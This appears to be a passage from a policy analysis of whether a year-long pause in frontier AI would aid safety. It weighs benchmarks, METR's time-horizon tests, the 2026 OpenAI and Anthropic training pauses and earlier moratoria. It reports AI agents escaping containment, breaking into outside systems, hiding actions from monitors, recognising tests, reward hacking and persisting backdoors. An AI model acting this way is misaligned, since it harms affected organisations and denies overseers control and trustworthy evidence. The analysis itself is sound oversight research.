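Automated researchers could fill part of the gap. Six hundred people working 2,000 hours a year put in 1.2 million hours. Wen and colleagues paid $22 an hour for agents and computing power, so the same number of agent-hours would cost about $26 million. An agent-hour isn't equivalent to a human hour, especially on problems without a clear score, and experiments on large models would be much more expensive. Wen and colleagues think the main bottleneck is becoming the design of tests that agents can improve against without exploiting flaws in them. That work requires experienced people, and a pause cannot quickly produce many more of them.

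### Failures nobody has seen yet

All of these experiments begin with a failure that researchers can already describe, and Barnett's argument is strongest for failures that they can't. Some failures appear mainly in larger models. One example is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, misbehaves in unrelated ways. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that only two of 12 open models with 8 to 671 billion parameters showed it consistently, and that larger models were more susceptible. Developers can often avoid the problem by stopping training earlier, but researchers limited to small models might never have noticed it.

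A stronger model may also find ways to misbehave that a weaker one misses. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compares models under pressure to meet a performance target. In 12.5% of cases, the larger of two OpenAI open models behaved unsafely where the smaller one had been safe. The larger model read the source code of its tools and exploited settings it found there, while the smaller one ran the tools as they were. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models showed the opposite pattern. The larger one was safe in 16.2% of cases where the smaller one failed, and worse in only 1.2%. Studying only the smaller model in each pair would not have shown whether the larger one would be safer.

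A fix may only hide the problem, even in a model that researchers already have. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a version of GPT-4o that was first trained to write insecure code and then trained on 10,000 examples of good behaviour. It gave almost no misaligned answers in the standard tests, but it still misbehaved on two of eight questions when its instructions resembled the original coding task. Similarly, 128 to 256 examples removed Canale's backdoor at every size when the trigger was known, but 4,096 examples usually didn't when it was unknown.

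Automating alignment research could make mistakes harder to spot. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that even honest AIs doing the research could produce convincing work with errors that neither they nor humans detect, because there is no reliable way to score much of alignment research. Developers would then be confident in an unsafe system. An extra year would help if people used it to check the work, but it could also produce more results that nobody can check.

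A high benchmark score is therefore hard to convert into a rate of safety progress. Suppose the baseline risk is 20% and the failures that researchers can already measure account for a quarter of it. Closing 65% of the gap on those failures would remove about 3 points, even if every benchmark improvement carried over fully to the dangerous system. Researchers would probably remove some of those 3 points without a pause, since the work is quick and cheap. The other 15 points would come from failures that have no benchmark yet, and these experiments don't measure how much a year of work would reduce them.

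## How long safety tests stay useful

Researchers would have to build tests for those unmeasured failures, and new models can make a test useless within months. During a pause, models stop improving while researchers keep writing tests. How far the researchers could catch up in a year depends on how long a good test takes to build and how long it stays useful.

The tests with the longest records measure what models can do, as a stand-in for tests of safety. A model that can't manage a long, complicated project by itself probably can't run a large cyberattack by itself either, whatever its intentions. Once models pass nearly every task, the tests no longer provide that reassurance.

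### METR's time horizons

The most closely watched capability test comes from METR, a nonprofit, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* METR gives AI agents a set of software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. It also pays skilled people to do most of the same tasks, to find out how long each takes. METR then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success on a task from how long the task takes people. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

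METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may work for less than two hours. Its success rate also varies among two-hour tasks and is not 50% on every one. A GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

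METR's test tasks are tidier than most real work because a computer has to be able to score them. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses company data to estimate the length of real tasks that models complete 80% of the time. His estimates are about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, less than a thirtieth of the length expected from METR's trend. METR (2026) also found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model has to use a computer by looking at the screen.

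METR has had to revise its task suite repeatedly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the suite in March and reported that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By November, METR (2025) said that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, that models could already complete many of them, and that it was building longer ones. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. In its February progress report, METR (2026) called the new version "nearly saturated". On 8 May, just over three months after the expansion, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

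The next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came on 20 November with new results for public models. It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). The update followed a year after METR first reported building longer tasks and more than six months after METR warned about the old suite. If horizons were doubling every four months, they tripled between the warning and the update.

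The time-horizon estimates became very uncertain well before the suite stopped working. Fitting the curve requires some tasks that the model fails, and Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The estimates of how long the tasks take humans are uncertain too. In a March note, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for this could shorten the best models' horizons by about 30%, but couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

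METR's time horizon trend is more reliable than its estimate for any one model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outsider's reanalysis, found that doubling times changed by less than 10% under every variation tested. The horizon estimates could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Forecasters mostly need the trend, but a rule about whether a particular model may go ahead needs the estimate for that model.

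Even with a working suite, evaluators can't test every model. An evaluation takes about 1,000 runs and at least one to two weeks of METR's time, partly because tasks break and staff have to check suspected cheating by hand. At the start of September 2026, METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a published time horizon.

### Other short lifetimes

FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level maths problems, lasted about 14 months. The best model solved about 5% of the problems when the set came out in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% of a corrected version, and Epoch AI, the research group that runs the test, declared it saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). METR's suite also lasted 14 months from its introduction to the warning, even with an expansion during that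 time.

Broader assessments also go out of date quickly. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) explains why the International AI Safety Report needed an update nine months after its first edition. In that time, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from more than 100 fields, rose from about 5% to 25%.

Some tests are easier to renew. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the problems in training, so the company built a replacement from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Security researchers keep finding new flaws that can be used as questions, but nobody produces a comparable supply of two-month research projects with known answers.

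### How a pause changes the arithmetic

If horizons double every four months, a test suite whose longest tasks are twice the best model's horizon stays useful for about four months. To last a year, it needs tasks eight times as long as that horizon. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that the best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The table starts from that level, about 40 hours.

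| How long the suite should last | Longest tasks needed | Time for one person to do one task |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 80 hours | 2 weeks |
| 1 year | 320 hours | 8 weeks |
| 2 years | 2,560 hours | 64 weeks |

Suppose a new suite takes a year to build. Without a pause, the best horizon will be 320 hours when the suite is ready, so the suite will need 2,560-hour tasks to last another year. A contractor would take more than a year just to attempt one. If a pause stops models from improving during that year, 320-hour tasks will be enough to last the following year, and a contractor can do one in two months.

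The pause therefore makes the tasks an eighth as long, if it stops progress for a full year. A net delay of six months would make them about a third as long. A shorter doubling time increases the benefit, because more doublings fit into a year. With The Information's figure of 3.6 months, the factor of eight would rise to about ten.

The work would still be expensive for a small nonprofit. Having three people attempt each of 30 tasks that last 320 hours would take 28,800 hours, or about 14 person-years. At $150 an hour, that is about $4.3 million, or 5% of the $84 million a year that IFP recommends for the government's AI standards centre. METR could instead rely on expert estimates of how long the tasks take, as it already does for some tasks, but estimates are less reliable than timing people.

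AI systems can't yet easily make up for the shortage of test designers. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. The newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, reached "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. A pause would keep AI help with test design near that level, although researchers might get more out of existing models with better tools and instructions.

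Another option is a test with no maximum score, which should stay useful longer than a pass-or-fail test because a model can always do better. METR tried this with a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which volunteers had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. It compared how much people and AI agents had to spend to get the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that agents were better value than people only up to a budget of between $0 and $3,300, depending on the model. Results from this kind of test need careful checking, since the apparent gains of two of the six models turned out to be random noise.

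### Models that recognise a test

Capability tests become too easy, and behaviour tests can also fail because an AI model recognises that it is being tested. Bostrom's model leaves out this second problem. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, which reports the model's safety testing, lists test awareness among the limits on what the company's alignment tests show. OpenAI later said that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this awareness.

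OpenAI also reported that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thinks equal scores mean developers are losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve. His inference is plausible but hard to check, because nobody can tell from a good score alone whether a model would behave well outside the test or did so only because it recognised the test.

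To judge whether a model is underperforming on purpose, researchers have relied partly on the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, which people or other AI systems can read. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes how a review of GPT-5's reasoning helped establish that the model probably wasn't doing this, and also caught many cases of cheating. METR warned at the time that extending the approach to more capable models would take considerable work. A 2025 paper with several OpenAI co-authors described reasoning text as a valuable but "fragile" source of evidence, according to Gizmodo.

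A model's reasoning is now a less reliable guide to its behavior. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* notes that GPT-6 Astra's system card reported a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use the model's reasoning. In its September 2026 safety overview, OpenAI said that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. Most of that evidence comes from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hid reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text, and considered it less likely overall than its predecessor to break security and safety restrictions. The results therefore point more to weaker monitoring than to worse behavior by the model. GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading monitors in some tests.

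The two problems make each other worse, because reasoning text is one of the main ways to find out that a model has recognised a test. A pause would stop them growing, and developers could use the year to build more realistic tests and retrain existing models to reason more openly. OpenAI says that preserving the ability to monitor models' reasoning is a core research goal.

A pause in 2025 would have stopped development at models whose reasoning was easier to monitor, and with each new generation, testers may have less reasoning they can monitor when a pause begins. This favours an earlier pause, against Greenblatt's and Bostrom's reasons for waiting. How strongly it does so depends on whether retraining can make models' reasoning easier to monitor again, which nobody has yet shown for the newest models.

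### Tests for abilities that no model has

During a pause, testers could evaluate the models they had skipped, time people on longer tasks, and repair faulty scoring, all without a stronger model. Tests for the models that come after the pause would be harder to build. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* made the general point in 2025 that nobody had yet built tests hard enough for the AI systems of 2027.

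People could check part of such a test without a stronger model. If human experts can complete a task and the scoring program accepts their solutions, the task is at least possible and the scoring isn't obviously broken. But a stronger model may find a way to cheat that no human tried, and METR finds many such problems only after it runs an agent on the task. Testers could also confirm that today's models don't recognise a disguised test, but as with alignment fixes, this would be only partial evidence about later models.

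The first stronger model after a pause would be the first real trial of the new tests. A rule that let developers resume work on a fixed date would leave no time for that trial. The trial might take two weeks if the test suite works smoothly, and much longer if it involves a thorough investigation.

### From a test result to a lower risk

As in Bostrom's model, tests lower the risk only by leading developers to hold back dangerous systems. For one system, the effect of a better test is roughly

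risk reduction ≈ baseline risk × increase in the share of dangerous models caught × chance that developers act on a failure

Suppose the next model has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if its developer launches it. A test that catches half of dangerous models lowers the risk to 10%, as long as the developer never launches a model that fails. If a year of work improves the test so that it catches 80%, the risk falls to 4%, so the year removes 6 percentage points. If developers act on only half of the failures, the year removes 3 points. If they act on every failure but a third of dangerous models recognise the improved test and behave well until it ends, the test catches only 53% and the year removes less than 1 point. These inputs are invented, and nobody has measured what share of dangerous models any existing test would catch.

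The benefit also fades as models improve. Tests built during a one-year pause would help most with models that arrive in the following year or so. If the first truly dangerous system came three years later, testers would have better methods and more experience but would need new tests.

Test results sometimes change what companies do. In August 2026, after deciding that Astra models might have a critical level of cyber capability, OpenAI required its strictest security safeguards for work involving them and kept many workloads paused until they met those requirements. Some of the affected work was evaluation, so evidence that a model may be dangerous can also slow the testing needed to clarify the risk.

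A case at Anthropic shows how an uncertain measurement can leave a decision open. The company has set a threshold at which AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems), Anthropic plans by then to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development closely. In August, it judged that it hadn't reached the threshold and invited METR to examine that judgement.

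After 11 weeks inside the company, METR's best guess was that AI capabilities there were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI. Anthropic's line falls within that range, and Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR researcher Ajeya Cotra thinks the company has already crossed it. More time might have narrowed the range, and a pause would have kept what METR was measuring from changing during those 11 weeks.

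Outsiders also can't check the results, and more time wouldn't have solved that. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. That concern would be weaker if every developer had stopped, but the information would still be useful to competitors once development resumed. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that METR's access depends on company policy. A government that ordered a pause could require access as part of it, and companies would find it harder to ignore tests that regulators can check.

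## What the training pauses of 2026 achieved

The closest thing to a trial of a pause came in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their training for a few weeks. Both did so after their models broke into other organisations' computers during security tests. Each company decided what to stop, made its own repairs and reported its own results, and no agreement required competitors to stop. These episodes are therefore closer to case studies than to a controlled experiment.

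Most of the training that stopped was reinforcement learning (RL), the stage in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for succeeding. Each task takes place in an "environment", a setting that may give the model files, tools and a way to run code. A capable model with tools and a strong incentive to succeed can do damage if the environment has a security flaw.

| Company | What stopped | For how long | Work done before the restart |
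|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Changes to its RL environments | About a month | Review and repair of the environments |
| OpenAI, summer | RL on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Stronger isolation, wider monitoring |
| OpenAI, until 28 August | Its largest planned RL run | Unpublished | The same, plus tests on smaller runs |
| Anthropic, summer | Outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks for the RL environments | Real-time blocking, stronger isolation |
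| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | RL training and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days | Attempted break-outs by AI agents, then repairs |

### OpenAI's summer pause

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI responded by stopping its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company restored a limited way to run code fairly quickly, then checked each kind of work separately before letting it resume.

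That post, dated 18 August, also disclosed the two-week halt to RL. It gives no start date, but *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, places the halt in July. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it used smaller runs to study how the models behaved. It restarted the large run on 28 August and was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September.

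OpenAI's concern about Astra's cyber capabilities was a second reason to slow down. On 7 August, Axios's *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow the model's development until it had suitable safeguards. Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face break-in.

Most of the work went into containing and monitoring the models. OpenAI separated risky workloads from the internet and from each other, and removed shared services that an agent might use to move between systems. It also extended its monitoring, which had concentrated on internal use and the main RL runs, to every RL run and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, used tools. If the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that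 it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the models it covers, and it will still need that computing power after the pause ends.

Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a test based on the July break-in. OpenAI gave both models some of the hardest tasks from the original evaluation and planted tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. Without the safeguards that customers' versions have, GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. But OpenAI credits the improvement to several long-running alignment projects, some of which began with changes to the earliest stage of training, so the two-week pause in the summer can't have contributed much.

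OpenAI also believes the safeguards its commercial products had in July would have prevented the break-in. Much of the repair work therefore gave research systems protection comparable to what customers' systems already had. This work was useful, and the halt kept the unprotected systems idle in the meantime, but it isn't the kind of safety progress that Greenblatt and Bostrom expect a longer pause to produce.

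### The September incident

On 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted, one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. The kill switch also failed, according to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI then stopped RL training and internal use of its frontier models.

Press accounts disagree about why OpenAI paused training. The Los Angeles Times connects the pause to OpenAI's disclosure, hours earlier, that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites during the summer. According to TechSpot, OpenAI's incident report links it to the escape on 20 September. The dates fit OpenAI's version better. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it resumed on 1 October,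 "11 days" after it stopped, which implies a start date of 20 September.

OpenAI had promised to restart only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. It barred internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own configuration that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. They also found ways to communicate across barriers meant to keep them apart. OpenAI fixed the flaws and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It says the agents found no easy route to the internet that would also have hidden their activity from the monitors.

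The summer's work had left serious holes in the defences it was meant to strengthen, but OpenAI found and repaired them in less than two weeks once it set agents to look for them. Both facts suggest that plenty of easy security work was left to do in September, and there may have been more in October.

Hardly anyone outside OpenAI has checked the repairs. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher into the company from 21 July to 11 August. They found, among other problems, a method that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* notes that they assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, so their findings don't measure the effect of the pauses. OpenAI told them that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the two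 groups had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

### Anthropic's interruptions

Anthropic began interrupting its training months before the summer, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In February, the company discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview. The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, a sign that it was trying to win rewards without doing the work properly. Anthropic went back to an earlier copy of the model and changed the environments that had taught it this behavior.

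By spring, Anthropic's staff were creating RL environments faster than they could check them. Some environments rewarded cheating, and others could be completed only by cheating. Anthropic also found that it had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning in a fraction of its runs, which could teach a model to hide its real reasoning. In April, it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt its review system. Reviewers flagged problems in more than 10% of the environments, and Anthropic restored those only after fixing them.

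In early April, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and paused most new product features. Some researchers also moved from training models to working on safeguards. Each team had to meet strict criteria before it could return to its old job, and most had done so by early summer. These moves were not a response to the summer's incidents, which Anthropic had not yet discovered, though Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes them alongside the summer pauses.

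The incidents became public on 30 July, when Anthropic disclosed three cases of Claude models gaining unauthorised access to real systems during outside tests. The UK AI Security Institute reported another on 4 August. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own. It also paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. Nolan (2026), in Fortune, calls this a pause in training unreleased models, which sounds broader than Anthropic's description. Anthropic had said in mid-August that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

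Anthropic told Axios that the pauses were meant to give it time to strengthen its isolated test environments and to start monitoring models in real time. It built a program that blocks an action as soon as a model tries to break out of a test, then ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked outside testers to confirm before each test that the model can't reach the internet, and to tell the model exactly what it may touch. By 31 August, the cybersecurity tests and most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some high-risk environments were still waiting for a manual review or a better version of the blocking program.

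Anthropic later recreated one of the incidents as a simulation and ran several models through it. Claude Mythos 5, which had behaved worst in the real incidents, took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. However, Anthropic found that one of the underlying faults, a habit of explaining away evidence that the target was real, had been getting less common across its models over time. It thinks better training environments are the most likely reason, but it could not find a single root cause. The summer pause may have helped a little, but the results can't show how much.

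Tests of the new safeguards gave mixed results. The real-time blocking program reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents. But a separate monitor, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the worst incident, because the model's reasoning described everything as a simulation. A company that had relied on that monitor as a condition for restarting would have been wrongly reassured.

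### The best evidence for a real improvement

The April freeze has the strongest evidence behind it, although it received less attention than the summer pauses. To see what bad environments do to a model, Anthropic trained one on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its restricted environment and attacked other systems. It also tampered with its own reward function and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on making biological weapons. The same model before this training did not behave as badly, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models.

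This experiment comes much closer than the others to identifying a cause, since it compares a model before and after one change. It suggests that removing faulty environments in April removed something that makes models dangerous, rather than merely containing dangerous models. But it doesn't measure what the freeze achieved, because all 80 of its environments were bad, whereas ordinary training mixed bad environments with a much larger number of good ones. Nobody trained one model on the unrepaired April mixture and another on the repaired one.

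OpenAI made a smaller before-and-after comparison when it paused internal use of a model earlier in the year. It replayed a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved, this time with new monitoring. The monitoring caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged the rest to be of low severity. After several weeks of renewed but limited use, the company had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards, according to IT Brief New Zealand. Replaying old cases keeps the difficulty of the test constant, but it can only show that a safeguard works against misbehaviour the company already knows about.

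### What a new incident after a restart means

The September escape is weak evidence that OpenAI's summer pause achieved little, because it is a single incident. As an illustration, if incidents of this size had been happening at random about once every two months, the chance of at least one in the next 23 days would be about 32% if the pause had no effect and about 17% if it halved the rate. Someone who had considered those two possibilities equally likely should put the probability of "no effect" at about 65% after the escape.

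Even that overstates what the incident shows, because the companies were looking much harder for incidents than before. After July, OpenAI reviewed its models' past activity and informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents. Anthropic's first search missed an incident from January, and the company found it only while collecting more records for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. If a pause halves the number of incidents but better monitoring doubles the share noticed, the number of reported incidents stays the same.

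Finishing the planned safeguards is only weak evidence that a pause succeeded, because a company can complete every item on its list and still have left off the most important one, as OpenAI's experience in September shows. The safeguards do appear to have lasted. OpenAI introduced a compulsory alignment test for Astra before wider internal use, and in November its *Managing frontier AI risk* listed isolated environments, alignment tests and monitoring among the company's protections. Safeguards that stay in place keep reducing risk after training resumes, but how long they will work is less certain, since OpenAI's newest models have become harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

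All of this evidence concerns incidents that did limited damage. Security and monitoring could also help prevent a catastrophe, since a misaligned system might first try to escape from the company that built it. But measures that reduce small escapes may not equally reduce the risk from a system able to defeat its developer's defences, and no one has measured how the two reductions are related.

### Why the results can't be multiplied up to a year

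The two RL pauses at OpenAI lasted 25 days in total, or about 7% of a year. Multiplying what they achieved by 15 to estimate the effect of a one-year pause would assume that every month of a pause is equally productive.

The effect of a two-week pause doesn't determine the effect of a one-year pause. Suppose that two weeks removed 1% of the risk, a number nobody has measured. If every two-week period removed the same share of the remaining risk, a year would remove about 23%. If each period removed half as much as the one before, because staff did the easiest repairs first, a year would remove only about 2%. A year could also remove much more than 23% if the most valuable work takes six months to produce anything, since a two-week pause would capture none of it.

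The 2026 pauses show signs of both problems. Isolating a research cluster is a large job, but once a company has done it, another year spent on the same cluster adds little. METR's investigation of Anthropic's incidents was initially due to take eight weeks, longer than either of OpenAI's RL pauses. Conceptual alignment research and new tests of dangerous abilities can take longer still. Short pauses therefore give the most evidence about quick repairs and the least about slow work, which is the main reason for wanting a year-long pause.

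The effect on catastrophic risk also can't be measured from the record. If Greenblatt is right that a year of well-used delay halves a 40% risk, and 25 days count in full at the same rate, the pauses would have removed a little under 2 percentage points. If a year of delay removes only 10% of the risk, they would have removed about 0.3 points. Neither change would be visible in a few months of incident reports. The 25-day figure is also probably too high, because OpenAI stopped only some of its work. OpenAI says that the new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but doesn't estimate how much they will delay its future models.

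The pauses were also short because the companies had limited goals. OpenAI restarted when it met its own security requirements, and Anthropic brought back each group of environments when they passed its checks. In that respect they followed Bostrom's advice to base the decision to go ahead on evidence, although each company judged its own evidence. A one-year pause would need many more goals, and most of them would have to come from alignment researchers, since security engineers finished the urgent repairs within weeks.

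## Governance work and earlier moratoria

The company pauses of 2026 ended too soon to show how a longer halt would affect laws, treaties and the means of enforcing them. Earlier moratoria in other fields are better evidence. Biologists paused some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958, and the US government stopped funding some virus research in 2014. Each moratorium was meant to give people time to agree on rules, but none led to final rules within twelve months.

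### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

Recombinant DNA combines genes from different species. In the early 1970s, some biologists feared that putting genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium common in laboratories and human intestines, might create a new disease. The biochemist Paul Berg met a small group of colleagues at MIT in April 1974. On 26 July they published a letter asking researchers to wait until an international conference had assessed the hazards. Many scientists protested, but everyone complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

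It helped that the group asked to stop only a few kinds of experiment. Time's *Doomsday* lists those that involved animal tumour viruses or made bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. Other recombinant work and commercial preparation could continue, and Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic technique that November.

The conference took place at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, seven months after the letter. About 150 scientists attended, along with lawyers and 16 journalists, and most agreed that the research should resume under strict guidelines. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) did not issue them until the summer of 1976.

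The guidelines matched each type of experiment to a level of containment, ranging from ordinary good laboratory practice to airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out. For some experiments, researchers also had to use bacteria so weakened that only one in 100 million would be expected to survive outside the laboratory. Legislators proposed laws in the 1970s, but none passed. NIH could still enforce its guidelines because it paid for the vast majority of the projects and could withhold the money.

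The 1974 moratorium was probably the most successful of the three as governance, but it may have removed very little risk. Within a few years, experience with engineered genes showed that the dangers were minimal. Nobody knew that at the time, though, and the precaution also did a lot to reassure the public.

### Nuclear tests, 1958 to 1963

Before the nuclear testing moratorium, experts from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva in the summer of 1958 and quickly agreed on how to detect tests. They concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90% of underground ones down to five kilotons (Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*). On 22 August, the day after the experts finished, President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. All three countries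 hurried to carry out tests in the weeks before talks on a permanent ban opened on 31 October.

The experts had not settled who would staff the posts or who could order an inspection, and the negotiators argued about both questions for years. The United States wanted inspectors on Soviet soil to tell underground tests from earthquakes. The Soviet Union at first demanded what amounted to a veto over inspections, partly because Khrushchev feared that inspectors would discover how weak his country was. New American data then suggested, wrongly, that detection was much harder than the experts had thought. The two sides had narrowed their differences by the spring of 1960, but on 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane.

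The moratorium had no inspections and no agreed condition for ending it. It lasted 34 months, until the Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961 and carried out more than 40 tests in about two months. President Kennedy said in a televised address, published by the White House as *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962), that the Soviet Union had spent many months secretly preparing the tests. A US official quoted in *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament* thought logistical preparations had probably started in the spring of 1961, and that Soviet weapon design had continued vigorously since 1958.

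The United States was less ready. It resumed underground tests within about two weeks, but did not test in the atmosphere until the spring of 1962. According to Kennedy's figures, the Soviet Union's preparation allowed it to go from 16 tests of between about one and five megatons before the moratorium to 30 by the end of 1961. The United States had carried out 20 such tests before the moratorium.

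Kennedy said that a free society couldn't keep its best scientists concentrating on an experiment that might never happen, and that American laboratories had learned all they could from the 1958 tests and needed new ones. If so, the moratorium slowed weapons research, more so for the less prepared side. Kennedy was defending a decision to test, so he had a reason to stress Soviet gains, though he told viewers that the Soviet tests had not given the Soviet Union nuclear superiority. He ruled out another uninspected moratorium, and repeated in his *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada* (1963) that he would not accept an indefinite one.

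The Partial Test Ban Treaty, signed on 5 August 1963, came nearly two years after the nuclear testing moratorium collapsed. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground, which avoided the dispute over inspections. France and China did not join and kept testing in the atmosphere for years. Still, Burr and Montford call the treaty a significant success for public health. They cite a 2001 US government study that tentatively linked fallout to more than 11,000 American deaths.

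The moratorium's contribution to the treaty is hard to judge. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had frightened both governments, and once Kennedy and Khrushchev wanted a deal, their negotiators finished it within two months of a conciliatory speech by Kennedy in June 1963. But they could move that fast partly because the United States had already proposed a similar limited ban in 1959, 1961 and 1962, so they had a usable draft from the years of failed talks.

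The moratorium also prompted work on verification. Sandia Lab News' *Happy 60th birthday to Vela, watchman for nuclear detonations* (2023) reports that the United States began developing satellites to detect nuclear explosions in 1959. The first pair was launched on 16 October 1963, six days after the treaty entered into force. The satellites could detect explosions in space, but only the fourth pair, launched in April 1967, could also detect those deep in the Earth's atmosphere.

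### Gain-of-function research, 2014 to 2017

Gain-of-function research makes a pathogen more dangerous, for example by helping it spread more easily, to understand how that might happen in nature. On 17 October 2014, the U.S. Government (2014) stopped new funding for experiments expected to do this to influenza, SARS or MERS viruses. It set the tasks and timetable in advance. An advisory board would assess the risks and benefits, the National Academies would hold a conference, and officials would write a policy. The recommendations would take six months and the policy another three, and the pause would end when the government adopted the policy.

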